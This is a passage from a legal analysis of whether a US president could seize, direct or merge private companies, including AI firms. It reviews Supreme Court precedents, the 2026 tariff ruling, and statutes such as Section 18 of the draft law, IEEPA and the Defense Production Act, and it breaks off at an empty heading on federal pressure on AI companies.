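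*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) arose from the Iran hostage crisis. After Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, President Jimmy Carter froze Iranian assets in the United States under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute that lets a president control transactions in property with a foreign interest during a declared emergency. Dames & Moore, an engineering company, was suing Iran for about $3.4 million for work on a planned nuclear power plant and had a court order tying up Iranian bank assets. In January 1981 Carter agreed to release the assets and end such lawsuits in exchange for the hostages. The companies could take their claims to an international tribunal instead.

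Rehnquist concluded that IEEPA authorized the president to cancel the court orders and move the assets. The Court also upheld his suspension of the lawsuits, though no statute authorized it, because presidents had long settled Americans' claims against foreign governments, and Congress had passed laws to help carry out those settlements and had not objected to this one. Rehnquist added that presidential acts fall along a spectrum, from those Congress expressly authorizes to those it expressly prohibits.

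This decision is the best modern precedent for a president who acts while Congress is silent. It is limited because the practice was specific and went back to the 1790s, and the companies still had another way to get their money. The Court also left open whether the government would owe them compensation.

In March 1995, after Congress had failed to pass a bill against permanently replacing strikers, President Bill Clinton issued an order denying federal contracts to companies that hired permanent replacements. He relied on a 1949 procurement statute that lets presidents set policies for economical and efficient purchasing. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled against him. The National Labor Relations Act lets employers hire permanent replacements during a strike over pay, and the judges held that a president could not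 take that right away through contract terms. They did not place the order in one of Jackson's categories, but the case resembles the steel dispute because in both, Congress had set the rules for labor conflicts and the president wanted different ones.

President George W. Bush lost *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006) because Congress had also set rules for military trials. The government planned to try Salim Hamdan, Osama bin Laden's former driver, before a military commission at Guantánamo Bay that could exclude him from parts of his trial. The military justice code required commissions to follow the same rules as courts-martial where practicable, and Bush had not shown why they could not. Justice John Paul Stevens did not decide whether a president could create commissions without Congress, but he wrote that a president with that power would still have to obey limits Congress had set under its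 own war powers. Bush then asked Congress for a new system, which it passed within four months.

*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) concerned a memorandum in which Bush told state courts to comply with a ruling by the International Court of Justice. The ruling required the United States to review the convictions of 51 Mexicans because the police had not told them they could contact their consulate. One of them, José Medellín, was on death row in Texas. Chief Justice John Roberts, calling Jackson's categories "the accepted framework", wrote that the treaties behind the ruling had no force in American courts until Congress passed a law to carry them out. Bush had tried to make the treaties enforceable himself, but they left that step to Congress, so Roberts placed the memorandum among acts against Congress's will. The memorandum therefore did not bind Texas, which executed Medellín that August.

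A president finally won such a conflict with Congress in foreign affairs in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015). A 2002 statute let Americans born in Jerusalem list "Israel" as their place of birth in their passports. Successive presidents refused to apply it because the United States took no position on who had sovereignty over the city. Justice Anthony Kennedy accepted that this defied Congress but ruled for the president, concluding that the Constitution gives the president alone the power to recognize foreign governments, partly through the clause on receiving ambassadors. Kennedy declined to endorse the government's much broader claim to exclusive power over diplomacy.

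Presidents have also done well recently in disputes over control of the executive branch. In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down most of the limits that protected the independence of regulatory agencies, as Totenberg (2026) reported in *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure*. Jackson's example of a president losing such a dispute involved one of those agencies, the Federal Trade Commission.

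A president can win in court even against a statute, but the cases where presidents have done so concerned recognizing governments and supervising federal agencies, so they give little support for seizing a company. In the one case where a president's order ended a private company's lawsuit without a statute authorizing it, he was settling a dispute with a foreign government.

### When an order cites a statute

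Truman's lawyers admitted that no statute authorized the seizure, so the steel companies could argue that he had violated the Constitution. That argument may be harder to make against a president who cites a statute, even one that gives him only weak support.

In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), Senator Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania and others sued to stop the closure of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard. They argued that officials had broken the procedures in a 1990 law on closing military bases, so the president had acted without authority and violated the separation of powers. Rehnquist, by then chief justice, answered that a president who goes beyond a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution, because otherwise every mistake about a statute would become a constitutional case. The steel case was different, he wrote, because it involved "the conceded absence of any statutory authority".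 He also held that if a statute leaves a decision to the president's discretion, courts cannot review how the president used that discretion.

Someone who thinks the government has misread a statute usually sues under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful actions by federal agencies. But the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an agency under that act. Someone challenging the president's own actions may therefore have only an ultra vires claim, which argues that an official acted without any legal power.

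*Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) made ultra vires claims harder to win. The commission had licensed a company to store spent nuclear fuel in western Texas. The state and a local landowner objected, but they could not bring the ordinary appeal because they had not become parties to the licensing proceeding. They asked the Court to hear them anyway, arguing that the commission had no power to grant the license. The Court refused. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that an ultra vires claim requires an agency to have gone entirely beyond its powers and violated a specific prohibition in a statute, and that the claim is not available to people who had another way to get a court's review. He compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass in football, which rarely works. Anthropic is among the companies that have lost an ultra vires claim.

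That decision concerned an agency, but the D.C. Circuit has applied the same test to a president. In October 2025 Trump demolished the East Wing of the White House to build a 90,000-square-foot ballroom with private donations. The National Trust for Historic Preservation, a nonprofit that Congress chartered in 1949, sued. It argued, among other things, that the president's staff had usurped Congress's constitutional power over federal property. In February 2026 the trial judge ruled that this was really a claim about statutes, so the Trust had no separate constitutional case. The Trust had not made an ultra vires claim either, and the judge refused to stop the project.

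The Trust added that claim a week later and won an injunction on March 31. Judges Millett and Garcia upheld the injunction in August, over a dissent, in *National Trust for Historic Preservation v. National Park Service* (2026). They were willing to grant ultra vires relief if a president relied on an "utterly unreasonable" or obviously wrong reading of a statute. The government cited a law on funding the "alteration" and "improvement" of the president's residence. The judges found that this law only covered what Congress might pay for and gave the president no power to build anything.

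A 1912 statute helped the Trust because it specifically prohibits erecting a building on federal parkland in Washington without Congress's express authority. Truman's seizure had violated no rule that explicit. If he had cited the section of the draft law on companies that failed to fill defense orders, and a court had treated the case as a dispute over that section, the steel companies would have needed, under today's test, to find a statute specifically forbidding what he did. The strongest evidence against him was Congress's refusal to pass a seizure power in 1947, which is not a statutory prohibition.

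The legal basis of an order and the official who carries it out can therefore change what a company has to prove:

| What the government relies on | Who acts | Usual claim | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| No statute | Any official | Constitutional | The Constitution does not give the president this power |
| A statute | A federal agency | Administrative Procedure Act | The statute, as the court reads it, does not allow the action |
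| A statute | The president or close staff | Ultra vires | The action goes entirely beyond the statute and violates a specific prohibition |

This gives government lawyers a reason to cite some statute in every order, even when the president would rather rely on the Constitution, because a bad statutory argument fares better than admitting there is none. But a president usually needs an agency to carry out an order, and a company may be able to sue the agency under the easier test. The ballroom judges applied that test to the National Park Service's part in the project. Judges might also disregard a statute that has nothing to do with the order, since *Dalton* involved a law that did give the president a role. And *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, decided after *Dalton*, shows that a company can still win when the president's order conflicts with another statute.

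A person also needs standing, meaning a concrete injury of their own, to sue at all. The ballroom injunction failed on this point. In *National Park Service v. National Trust for Historic Preservation* (August 31, 2026), five Supreme Court justices let construction continue while the government asked the Court to take the case. The Trust had relied on one member, an architectural historian who expected to walk near the White House about once a month and said the ballroom would spoil the view. The majority thought this was probably not an injury a court could hear, and did not rule on whether the project was legal. Roberts, writing for the four dissenters, called the construction "likely unlawful".

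A company that the government had seized or ordered to merge would have standing, because it would lose control of its own property, but almost anyone else who objected might not. The Supreme Court majority also gave weight to sworn statements from intelligence and military officials that delay would endanger security. Judge Pine stopped the steel seizure in 1952 despite similar statements. A company today should expect the government to submit such statements, but it would have a much stronger injury than the Trust's to weigh against them.

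### The tariff ruling

Presidents now mostly defend their orders by citing statutes, so much depends on how broadly judges read those statutes. In the most important recent decision on this, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 on February 20, 2026, that IEEPA does not let a president impose tariffs.

In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and the trade deficit. He imposed tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from nearly every trading partner, and at one point raised the total tariff on most Chinese goods to 145 percent. His lawyers conceded that a president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime. They relied instead on a clause in IEEPA that lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property.

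Six justices agreed that these words do not cover tariffs. Roberts wrote that a tariff is a tax and that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. IEEPA lists nine things a president may do to foreign transactions, including blocking and prohibiting them, and none raises revenue. Many statutes let officials "regulate" something, but the government could not find one in which that word included a power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate the trading of securities, but everyone agrees that it cannot tax trades. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax. When Congress lets presidents set tariffs, it mentions duties and usually caps their rate or duration.

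The government cited *Dames & Moore* as evidence that courts read IEEPA broadly in an emergency. Roberts called that decision "exceedingly narrow" and pointed out that even there the Court had found that IEEPA's text did not authorize suspending the lawsuits.

The importers did not have to meet the strict test for ultra vires claims. Congress has given a specialized court, the Court of International Trade, the power to hear cases about tariff laws, and the justices decided what the statute meant. Trump might have had a better chance if the justices had asked only whether his reading was utterly unreasonable, since three of them agreed with it.

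#### Major questions

Roberts made a second argument that only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined. Under the major questions doctrine, a claim of vast power under a statute requires clear authorization from Congress. The Court had used this approach in 2022 against a federal vaccine mandate covering 84 million people, and in 2023 against President Joe Biden's plan to cancel $430 billion in student loans. In each case the statute could arguably be read to grant the power, but the justices doubted that Congress had meant to grant so much.

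Roberts thought the tariffs were a stronger case for the doctrine. The government had cited projections that they would cut the deficit by $4 trillion, and in IEEPA's first half century no president had used it to impose tariffs. He also saw no exception to the doctrine for emergency statutes, quoting Jackson's warning from the steel case that emergency powers tend to create emergencies. Dozens of emergencies declared under IEEPA were still in force, including the one from the Iran hostage crisis. Congress can end one against a president's wishes only if it has enough votes to override a veto.

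Roberts stretches Jackson's point. Jackson was warning against presidents claiming emergency powers directly from the Constitution, and preferred that Congress grant them by statute. Roberts used the warning to decide whether Congress had granted such a power. The two positions are compatible, but Roberts's makes it harder for a president to rely on an old, broadly worded emergency law.

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the doctrine was unnecessary because an ordinary reading led to the same result. She reasoned that "regulate" does not normally mean "tax" and that Congress has always granted tariff powers explicitly and with limits. Gorsuch objected that she was using the doctrine under another name. He noted that she had read broad statutes generously in earlier cases, including those about vaccines and student loans, and that her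 evidence about IEEPA's context looked a lot like the considerations in those rulings.

Gorsuch has a point about the overlap, but the difference could still decide a case. Kagan thought the key word in IEEPA had a fairly settled meaning that excluded taxes. If a statute's ordinary meaning covered a president's action, she might uphold the action where Roberts would still demand more explicit language. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) points out that only the parts of Roberts's opinion that six justices joined are binding.

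#### Foreign affairs and national security

Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He argued that a tariff is a normal way to regulate imports, and that people had understood the Constitution's phrase "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations" to include tariffs since the founding. IEEPA also lets a president ban imports altogether, which is more drastic than taxing them. In 1975 an appeals court had ruled that the same words in an earlier statute allowed President Richard Nixon's temporary import surcharge. Congress reused the words in IEEPA two years later, so Kavanaugh thought it would have expected them to mean the same thing.

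The history is his best argument. Roberts answered that a single cautious ruling from a specialized court had not settled what the words meant. Nixon's surcharge also lasted less than five months and stayed within rates Congress had already approved.

Kavanaugh thought the statute was clear enough to satisfy the major questions doctrine, but he also argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. In his view, Congress often means to give presidents flexibility in foreign affairs and national security, so judges should not assume that it would have spelled out every major power. Roberts replied that this made little sense for tariffs, since Congress alone holds that power in peacetime. He did not say whether the doctrine would apply to a power that the president and Congress share.

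In the tariff case, no majority decided whether the major questions doctrine applies to foreign affairs. The three dissenters would exempt foreign affairs, three justices applied the doctrine to a foreign-affairs statute but stressed that the case was about taxes, and the other three did not use it. A president who wanted to take control of American companies would therefore try to present the order as a national security measure. The companies would call it domestic economic policy, and some of the dissenters might agree, because all three had joined major questions rulings against Biden's domestic programs.

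### Does repeating an act make it legal?

Under Frankfurter's idea of historical gloss, presidents might gain powers by using them repeatedly. The Supreme Court's answer has been mixed. In *Dames & Moore*, Rehnquist wrote that "past practice does not, by itself, create power". But in the same sentence, quoting the 1915 oil case, he added that a long practice known to Congress and accepted by it raises a presumption that Congress consented. Lawyers opposing a president usually quote the first half, and the president's lawyers can quote the second. The full sentence means that practice is evidence of Congress's consent. Congress could then withdraw that consent by passing a law, although the president could veto it.

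Frankfurter's version goes further, because he thought practice could show what the words "executive Power" mean. The justices split over this approach in *National Labor Relations Board v. Noel Canning* (2014), a case about appointments presidents make without Senate approval while the Senate is in recess. All nine ruled against President Barack Obama, who had filled three seats during a three-day break. But five relied on the history of recess appointments to conclude that presidents could make them during longer breaks in the middle of a Senate session. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the other four, called this an "adverse-possession theory of executive authority", after the rule that lets someone who occupies land openly for long enough become its owner.

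The dispute returned in January 2026, when Trump sent forces into Venezuela and removed its president. Franklin Rosenblatt, a law professor and retired Army lawyer, applied the steel case to the operation in Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Venezuela Legal Defense Rests on Youngstown ‘Gloss’ Idea* (2026). Congress had not passed a law for or against the operation, but the United States had ratified the United Nations Charter, which prohibits using force against another country's territory. Rosenblatt concluded that Trump had acted against Congress's will, which is when a president's power is weakest.

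He expected the government to cite past practice in response. In 1989 William Barr, then a Justice Department lawyer, wrote a secret opinion concluding that a president could override the UN Charter. A few months later the United States invaded Panama and arrested its ruler, Manuel Noriega. Officials reportedly relied on Barr's opinion again for Venezuela. On this argument, the Panama invasion, which Congress did not stop, is evidence of what a president may do in Venezuela.

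Both sides have weaknesses. Rosenblatt treats the Charter as an instruction from Congress, but only the Senate votes on treaties, and in *Medellín* the Court refused to enforce a different article of the Charter without further legislation. That makes it less certain that Congress had opposed the operation. The historical argument also fits Frankfurter's conditions poorly. Presidents have often used force abroad without asking Congress, but Frankfurter required a practice that Congress had never questioned. Congress objected in 1973 by passing the War Powers Resolution, over Nixon's veto, to limit such operations. If the practice is defined more narrowly, as invading countries to arrest their leaders, there are few examples.

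Military operations also show how a practice can grow without anyone deciding whether it is legal. Few people have standing to challenge an invasion, and judges are reluctant to hear those who try. A similar problem arose on a smaller scale in the ballroom case, where the government cited three earlier projects, including a tennis stadium and a police stable, that the Park Service had built in Washington without specific approval from Congress. Millett and Garcia answered that nobody had challenged those projects in court, and that judges must still check whether an agency's past practice is legal.

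History helps a president much less in a dispute over seizing companies. Owners have standing to sue, so they can get a ruling on a new seizure before it becomes a practice, as the steel companies did. In the tariff case, Roberts counted the lack of any earlier example as a reason to doubt that the president had the power.

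## Laws that still let a president direct or take over companies

When Congress passed the Defense Production Act for the Korean War in 1950, Title II let the president requisition equipment, materials and factories. The president had to find that the need was immediate, that no other source would do, and that the government had tried every other way to get the property on fair terms.

Congress narrowed this power in 1951 and let it expire in 1953. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, the titles on price and wage controls, labor disputes and credit controls also ended that year. Congress renewed only Titles I, III and VII, which make up most of today's Act.

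A president who wants to take possession of a factory now has to use a different law. Several remain, and under most of them, if a company does not fill a government order, the government may take the plant, run it and pay rent.

### Section 18 of the Selective Service Act

Section 18 of the 1948 draft law, which Truman did not use in the steel dispute, is still in force as 50 U.S.C. 3816, although the act's power to draft people ended in 1973.

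Under the current text in Title 50 of the U.S. Code (*War and National Defense*), the president must first decide that national security requires "prompt delivery" of articles or materials that Congress has authorized to be bought exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic program. The president can then order them from anyone whose plant, mine or other facility can produce them, including a plant the owner could readily convert. The company must put the order ahead of its other work and fill it on the president's schedule.

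If the company "refuses or fails" to do this, the president may take "immediate possession" of the plant and have a government agency operate it. The word "fails" seems to cover a company that wants to deliver but cannot, perhaps because its workers are on strike. The government must pay "fair and just compensation" for the goods and as rent for the plant. Willfully disobeying an order is a felony, punishable by up to three years in prison, a fine of up to $50,000, or both.

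Since 1973 the president has had to notify the armed services committees of any order worth more than $25 million, then wait 60 days of continuous session, during which either house can block the order. Days in long recesses don't count. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one house cannot veto executive action on its own, so the blocking power is probably invalid, and a court would have to decide whether the waiting period is still valid without it. The $25 million threshold applies to each order separately, so officials might try to split a large purchase into smaller ones.

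The government may take a plant under section 18 only to produce what it needs. It could hire another company to run the plant, as the Army did at S. A. Woods in 1942, but the owner would keep title. The section does not authorize taking a plant to close or sell it.

One clause covers a whole industry, but only the steel industry. The clause lets the president require all American steel producers to reserve an equal percentage of their output for military orders, and take the plants of any that refuse.

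### Taking plants when war is near

A similar power in Title 10, the part of federal law that governs the armed forces, applies only "in time of war or when war is imminent". It descends from the 1916 act that Wilson used against individual factories. Older articles cite it as section 2538, but Congress renumbered it as section 4882, effective January 2022, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*.

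The president, through the head of any department, can order "necessary products or materials" that a company usually makes or is able to make. If the company refuses the order, or will not sell at the price the department head decides is reasonable, the president can take its plant. The plant must either make arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies for the armed forces", or be one that the department head thinks its owner could readily convert to make them.

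The government owes fair compensation for the goods and a fair rent for the plant. Disobeying carries up to three years in prison and a fine.

Unlike section 18, this law has no dollar limit and no waiting period. But it allows possession only if the owner "refuses", so a company that tried to deliver but could not would have a good defense. Congress did not define "imminent" or require a declaration of war, so a president could try to use the law before any fighting began.

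Congress wrote both laws with factories in mind. They refer to articles, materials, products and supplies, but not to software or services. In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a federal appeals court held that "articles" in a trade statute meant physical things, not digital files. A court might read section 18 the same way. "Products" and "supplies" in the Title 10 law could be broader.

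### Ships, transport and communications

Another section of the U.S. Code, 50 U.S.C. 82, covers ships and war material for the Navy. If the owner of a suitable factory refuses or fails to give a Navy order preference, the president may take the factory "or any part thereof".

Wilson's railroad clause also remains law, as 10 U.S.C. 2644. The president now acts through the secretary of defense and does not have to place an order first, but the clause still covers only transportation in wartime.

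Under section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. 606), a president can act on radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, or a "state of public peril or disaster or other national emergency". To act on wire communication, the president has to proclaim "a state or threat of war involving the United States".

In both cases the president can suspend the normal regulations, close stations, remove equipment, or let a federal department take "use or control" of them. Control of wire facilities must end within six months after the war or threat is over. The government must pay just compensation. An owner who rejects its offer receives 75 percent of the amount offered and can sue for more. Disobeying usually carries up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $1,000, or $5,000 for a company, but someone who disobeys with intent to harm the United States can get up to 20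 years.

A president might use the wire provisions to take over an internet provider's network, but they fit an AI company poorly. Wire communication includes facilities and services incidental to sending messages, so government lawyers could argue that data centers are covered because they exchange data with customers over cables. But the computers that train an AI model mostly perform calculations and do not carry other people's messages.

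### Property with a foreign owner

To use IEEPA, the emergency law at issue in the tariff ruling, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least in substantial part from abroad. He can then investigate, block, regulate, "direct and compel", or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest".

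Congress gave the president power to "direct and compel" transactions and other dealings in foreign-linked property, not a general power to run companies. The required link may be fairly loose. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court let the government freeze the assets of an Illinois charity that was itself an American corporation. The court looked at who was meant to benefit from the property, and the charity spent its money on people abroad. An American company with a few foreign shareholders is a different case, because shareholders do not ordinarily own the company's property.

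Congress added a power to confiscate property in the Patriot Act of 2001. Unlike freezing, confiscation takes the property away from its owner. The president can use this power only if the United States is "engaged in armed hostilities" or foreigners have attacked it. He can take only the property of foreign people, organizations or countries that he finds to have planned, authorized, aided or taken part in the hostilities or attack. Ownership then passes to any agency or person he chooses. In March 2003 President George W. Bush used this power to take about $1.7 billion in frozen Iraqi assets.

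IEEPA's confiscation power does not cover American-owned property, even during a war. The law has no rule requiring payment for property that is confiscated. Its penalties are the heaviest in this group of laws. A willful violation can bring 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The government can also impose a civil penalty of twice the value of the transaction without bringing a criminal case.

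### Condemning land

General condemnation law lets the government take permanent ownership of property, but mainly land and buildings. Under 40 U.S.C. 3113, an official may condemn real estate for a public use "under judicial process", but only if another law already authorizes the official to acquire it.

The government can use a declaration and deposit procedure to get title before a court settles the price, though Truman's lawyers considered this too slow in 1952. The military departments can also condemn land under 10 U.S.C. 2663, and during war or when war is imminent, they can use the land as soon as they start the case. These laws need no criminal penalty because the owner has no order to fill and a court can enforce the transfer.

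If Congress had authorized the acquisition, an official could condemn a data center's land and building this way. These laws would not let the official take the company's shares, models or employment contracts. A separate law, 28 U.S.C. 1498, lets the government use a patented invention or copyrighted work without permission and leaves the owner to sue for payment, but it does not require an owner to hand over a secret.

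### Priorities and allocations

The Defense Production Act covers far more of the economy than these laws do, although it no longer lets the government take possession of a business. Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, describes "fairly heavy-handed economic control" under the Act. Congress has broadened the Act's definition of national defense, which now includes energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure.

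The Act's main powers to compel companies are in section 101 of Title I (50 U.S.C. 4511). The president can use a priority order to move a contract to the front of a company's queue if the president considers the order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". To ensure that priority, the president can also "require acceptance and performance" of a contract by anyone capable of carrying it out, so a company may have to take on work it would have turned down.

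The Commerce Department runs the priority system for most industrial goods. The system has two ratings, DO and DX, and DX orders go ahead of DO orders. A contractor passes the rating on to its suppliers, so their work on the order gets priority too. Congress excluded "contracts of employment" from this power, so a president cannot use a priority order to assign engineers to a new employer.

Allocation lets the president decide where a resource goes, regardless of who ordered it first. The president can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" and attach conditions. During the Korean War, the government rationed aluminum and copper between military and civilian producers (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*). It also used this power to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

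Under the Commerce Department's rules, an allocation order can do one of three things:

- reserve part of a company's materials or capacity for future defense orders;
- direct a company to take a particular action, such as stopping production of one item or using a facility for another purpose;
- cap how much of a resource anyone may use for a given purpose.

A priority order might require an AI company to handle the Army's requests before those of other customers. An allocation order might require the company to reserve a third of its computing capacity for the Army before the Army had sent any requests.

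Before using the allocation power to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting the civilian supply. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition for using Title I at all, but the statute requires them only for controls on general civilian distribution.

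The Commerce Department's own rules limit allocation further. The department is to use it only if priority orders would not be enough or would disrupt the economy too much. It must also spread the burden fairly among suppliers, without making any company give up a disproportionate share of its civilian market. The department wrote these limits and could change them.

A company filling a priority order under Title I is making a sale, and Title I has no formula for compensation. The company may not charge more than it would for a comparable unrated order. Another section protects it from liability if obeying the government makes it break another contract. Anyone who willfully disobeys faces up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both. For a large company, the fine matters less than the risk to its executives and the government's right to ask a court to enforce the order.

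Allocating "facilities" more plausibly means deciding how to use a factory's capacity than giving the factory to a new operator. A president might argue that it includes both, but the Act's history is a strong reason to reject that reading. In 1950 Congress put the power to take property in Title II, with its own conditions and payment rules. Title II would have been largely unnecessary if Title I already allowed the same thing.

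### Can a company refuse to make something new?

Agencies and scholars disagree about whether Title I can force a company to supply something it does not already sell. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security think it can. James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the military's highest court, reads the Act more narrowly. In a passage Rozenshtein quotes, he argues that if Congress wanted to require this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law".

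Section 101 partly supports each side. It lets the president compel acceptance "for the purpose of assuring such priority", and a company that does not sell a product has no queue of orders for it. Rozenshtein groups compelled acceptance with allocation, but the sentence ties it to priorities, which supports Baker. Section 18 and the Title 10 law also support him. Both mention plants that an owner could convert to new products, so Congress knew how to cover conversion when it wanted to.

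The phrase that best supports the agencies is "capable of their performance", because a company can be capable of making something it has never made. The Title 10 law also covers goods that a company is merely capable of producing.

The agencies can also point to March 2020, when President Trump directed officials to use the Act to make General Motors accept contracts for ventilators. General Motors made cars, but it had already begun working with a ventilator company. It did not challenge the order in court, so no judge decided whether Trump could have forced an unwilling company to start such work from scratch.

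The Commerce Department's rule on accepting orders, 15 C.F.R. 700.13, partly supports Baker. A company generally must accept every rated order, but it may reject one "for an item not supplied or for a service not performed". It may also refuse a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale.

Another exception covers items a company makes only for its own use, if it has not filled any orders for them in two years. That could protect an AI model that a company had never offered to customers.

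These exceptions apply unless the department directs otherwise, so the department treats the right to refuse as something it can withdraw. If Baker is right, the statute itself protects the company, and the department cannot remove that protection.

Baker's reading fits the priority clause better, mainly because the government can compel a company to accept an order only to serve a priority. It is harder to predict how courts would read the allocation clause, which is much broader. Baker calls its language the sort that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching". The government has barely used the clause since the Korean War, so courts have had little chance to interpret it.

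Rozenshtein notes that Congress clearly meant the Act to direct parts of the economy. But he thinks an order becomes harder to defend as it moves away from priority access to existing products. A president who used allocation to redesign a product would rely on very general wording for an unfamiliar purpose. After the tariff ruling, at least three justices would probably want clearer wording.

### Information, money and voluntary agreements

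Section 705 of Title VII (50 U.S.C. 4555) lets the president require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony when necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. Officials can use this power to study whether American industry could meet defense needs. President Biden relied on it in 2023 for his reporting rules for AI developers. A company that willfully refuses to comply faces the same maximum penalty as under Title I.

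The government can use this information to learn what a company has and decide what to order. Section 705 does not let officials keep a company's property or tell it how to run its business.

Under Title III, the president can support companies' defense production with loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. The Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion for the Act's programs in fiscal year 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service. A company can turn the money down, but if it accepts, the government may attach conditions.

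Section 708 of the Act (50 U.S.C. 4558), which covers voluntary agreements, comes closest to combining companies. Competitors that share plans or divide up work risk breaking antitrust law, a problem that also worried the railroads before Wilson took them over. Section 708 gives them a defense in court if they are developing or carrying out an agreement the government has approved.

The president must first find that there may be "a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". Officials can then consult the companies under rules that provide for government supervision and meeting records. The attorney general must find that a less anticompetitive arrangement could not reasonably achieve the purpose. The antitrust defense does not protect companies whose purpose is to violate antitrust law.

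President Trump made a finding in the same words in a June 11, 2026 memorandum to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, which The Jerusalem Post quoted in *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. Such a finding lets the government start talks with companies but does not oblige any of them to join an agreement.

Shipping companies have used section 708 to plan how they would carry military cargo in an emergency, and medical suppliers used it to coordinate during the pandemic. AI companies could use it to share safety research or plan a common response to an attack. The government can encourage them to cooperate, or threaten to use its other powers if they refuse, but section 708 does not let it order them to do so.

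### Renewing the Act

In September 2026, Trump said the Defense Production Act and other security laws already gave the government power to deal with AI threats (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*). Most of the Act was due to expire less than three months later.

Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times, by Taxpayers for Common Sense's count, but not always on time. It lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. Congress revived it in November 2025 with an expiration date of January 30, 2026, and the annual defense bill passed that December extended it to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

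A temporary spending law then moved it to December 11, 2026. The extension is one sentence long and appears alongside similar ones for grain inspection and cybersecurity (Congressional Record, 2026). GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the Senate passed the law 90 to 6, the House passed it 370 to 48, and Trump signed it on September 2.

On December 5, 2026, the Act was six days from expiring and a longer renewal was still pending. The main proposal, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would extend the Act to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

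The annual defense bill offers another route. In June, Hill (2026) proposed including a five-year extension in the bill, in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

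The modernization bill would also restrict Title I. A president could use the priority power only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. In the text before Congress, control over the general civilian distribution of a material could last no more than a year, with one extension of up to 180 days. The time limit would probably matter more than the emergency requirement, because a president can declare a national emergency without Congress's approval.

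If Congress missed the deadline, the president would lose the Act's priority and allocation powers and its funding tools. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections that do not expire. They cover voluntary agreements, the liability protection for companies that obey orders, the review of foreign investments, and a ban on using the Act to control wages or prices without Congress's approval. The section granting the power to demand information is not among those four, but under its own wording the power lasts for two years after the Act ends.

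Congress has to keep renewing the president's power to make companies fill certain orders first. During a lapse in that power, a president could still place compulsory military orders and take the plants of companies that refused them, because Section 18 and the Title 10 law have no expiry date.

None of these laws mentions merging companies or combining their ownership:

| Law | When it applies | Can the government take possession? | What can it order? | Does it mention combining companies? |
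|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 18, 50 U.S.C. 3816 | The military or atomic program needs prompt delivery | Yes, if a company refuses or fails to fill an order | Production and delivery | No; steel producers can have to reserve equal shares of output |
| 10 U.S.C. 4882 | War, or when war is imminent | Yes, if a company refuses an order | Production and delivery | No |
| 50 U.S.C. 82 | Orders for ships or naval war material | Yes, if a company refuses or fails to give an order preference | Production and delivery | No |
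| 10 U.S.C. 2644 | War | Yes, of transportation systems | Use of the system for troops, supplies and other emergency needs | No, though Wilson ran railroads together under its predecessor |
| 47 U.S.C. 606 | A proclaimed emergency for radio; war or a threat of war for wire | Yes, of communications facilities | Closure of stations or removal of equipment | No |
| IEEPA | A declared emergency with a foreign source | Only by confiscating certain foreign property during hostilities or after an attack | Limits on dealings in property with a foreign interest | No |
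| General condemnation law | An official has authority to acquire the land | Yes, of real estate, permanently | Nothing beyond giving up the property | No |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | National defense needs | No | Priority, acceptance of contracts and allocation | No |
| Defense Production Act, section 708 | A possible direct threat to national defense | No | Nothing; companies choose whether to join | No, but it protects approved cooperation from antitrust claims |

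## Federal pressure on AI companies under existing law, 2023 to 2026

### Biden's reporting rules

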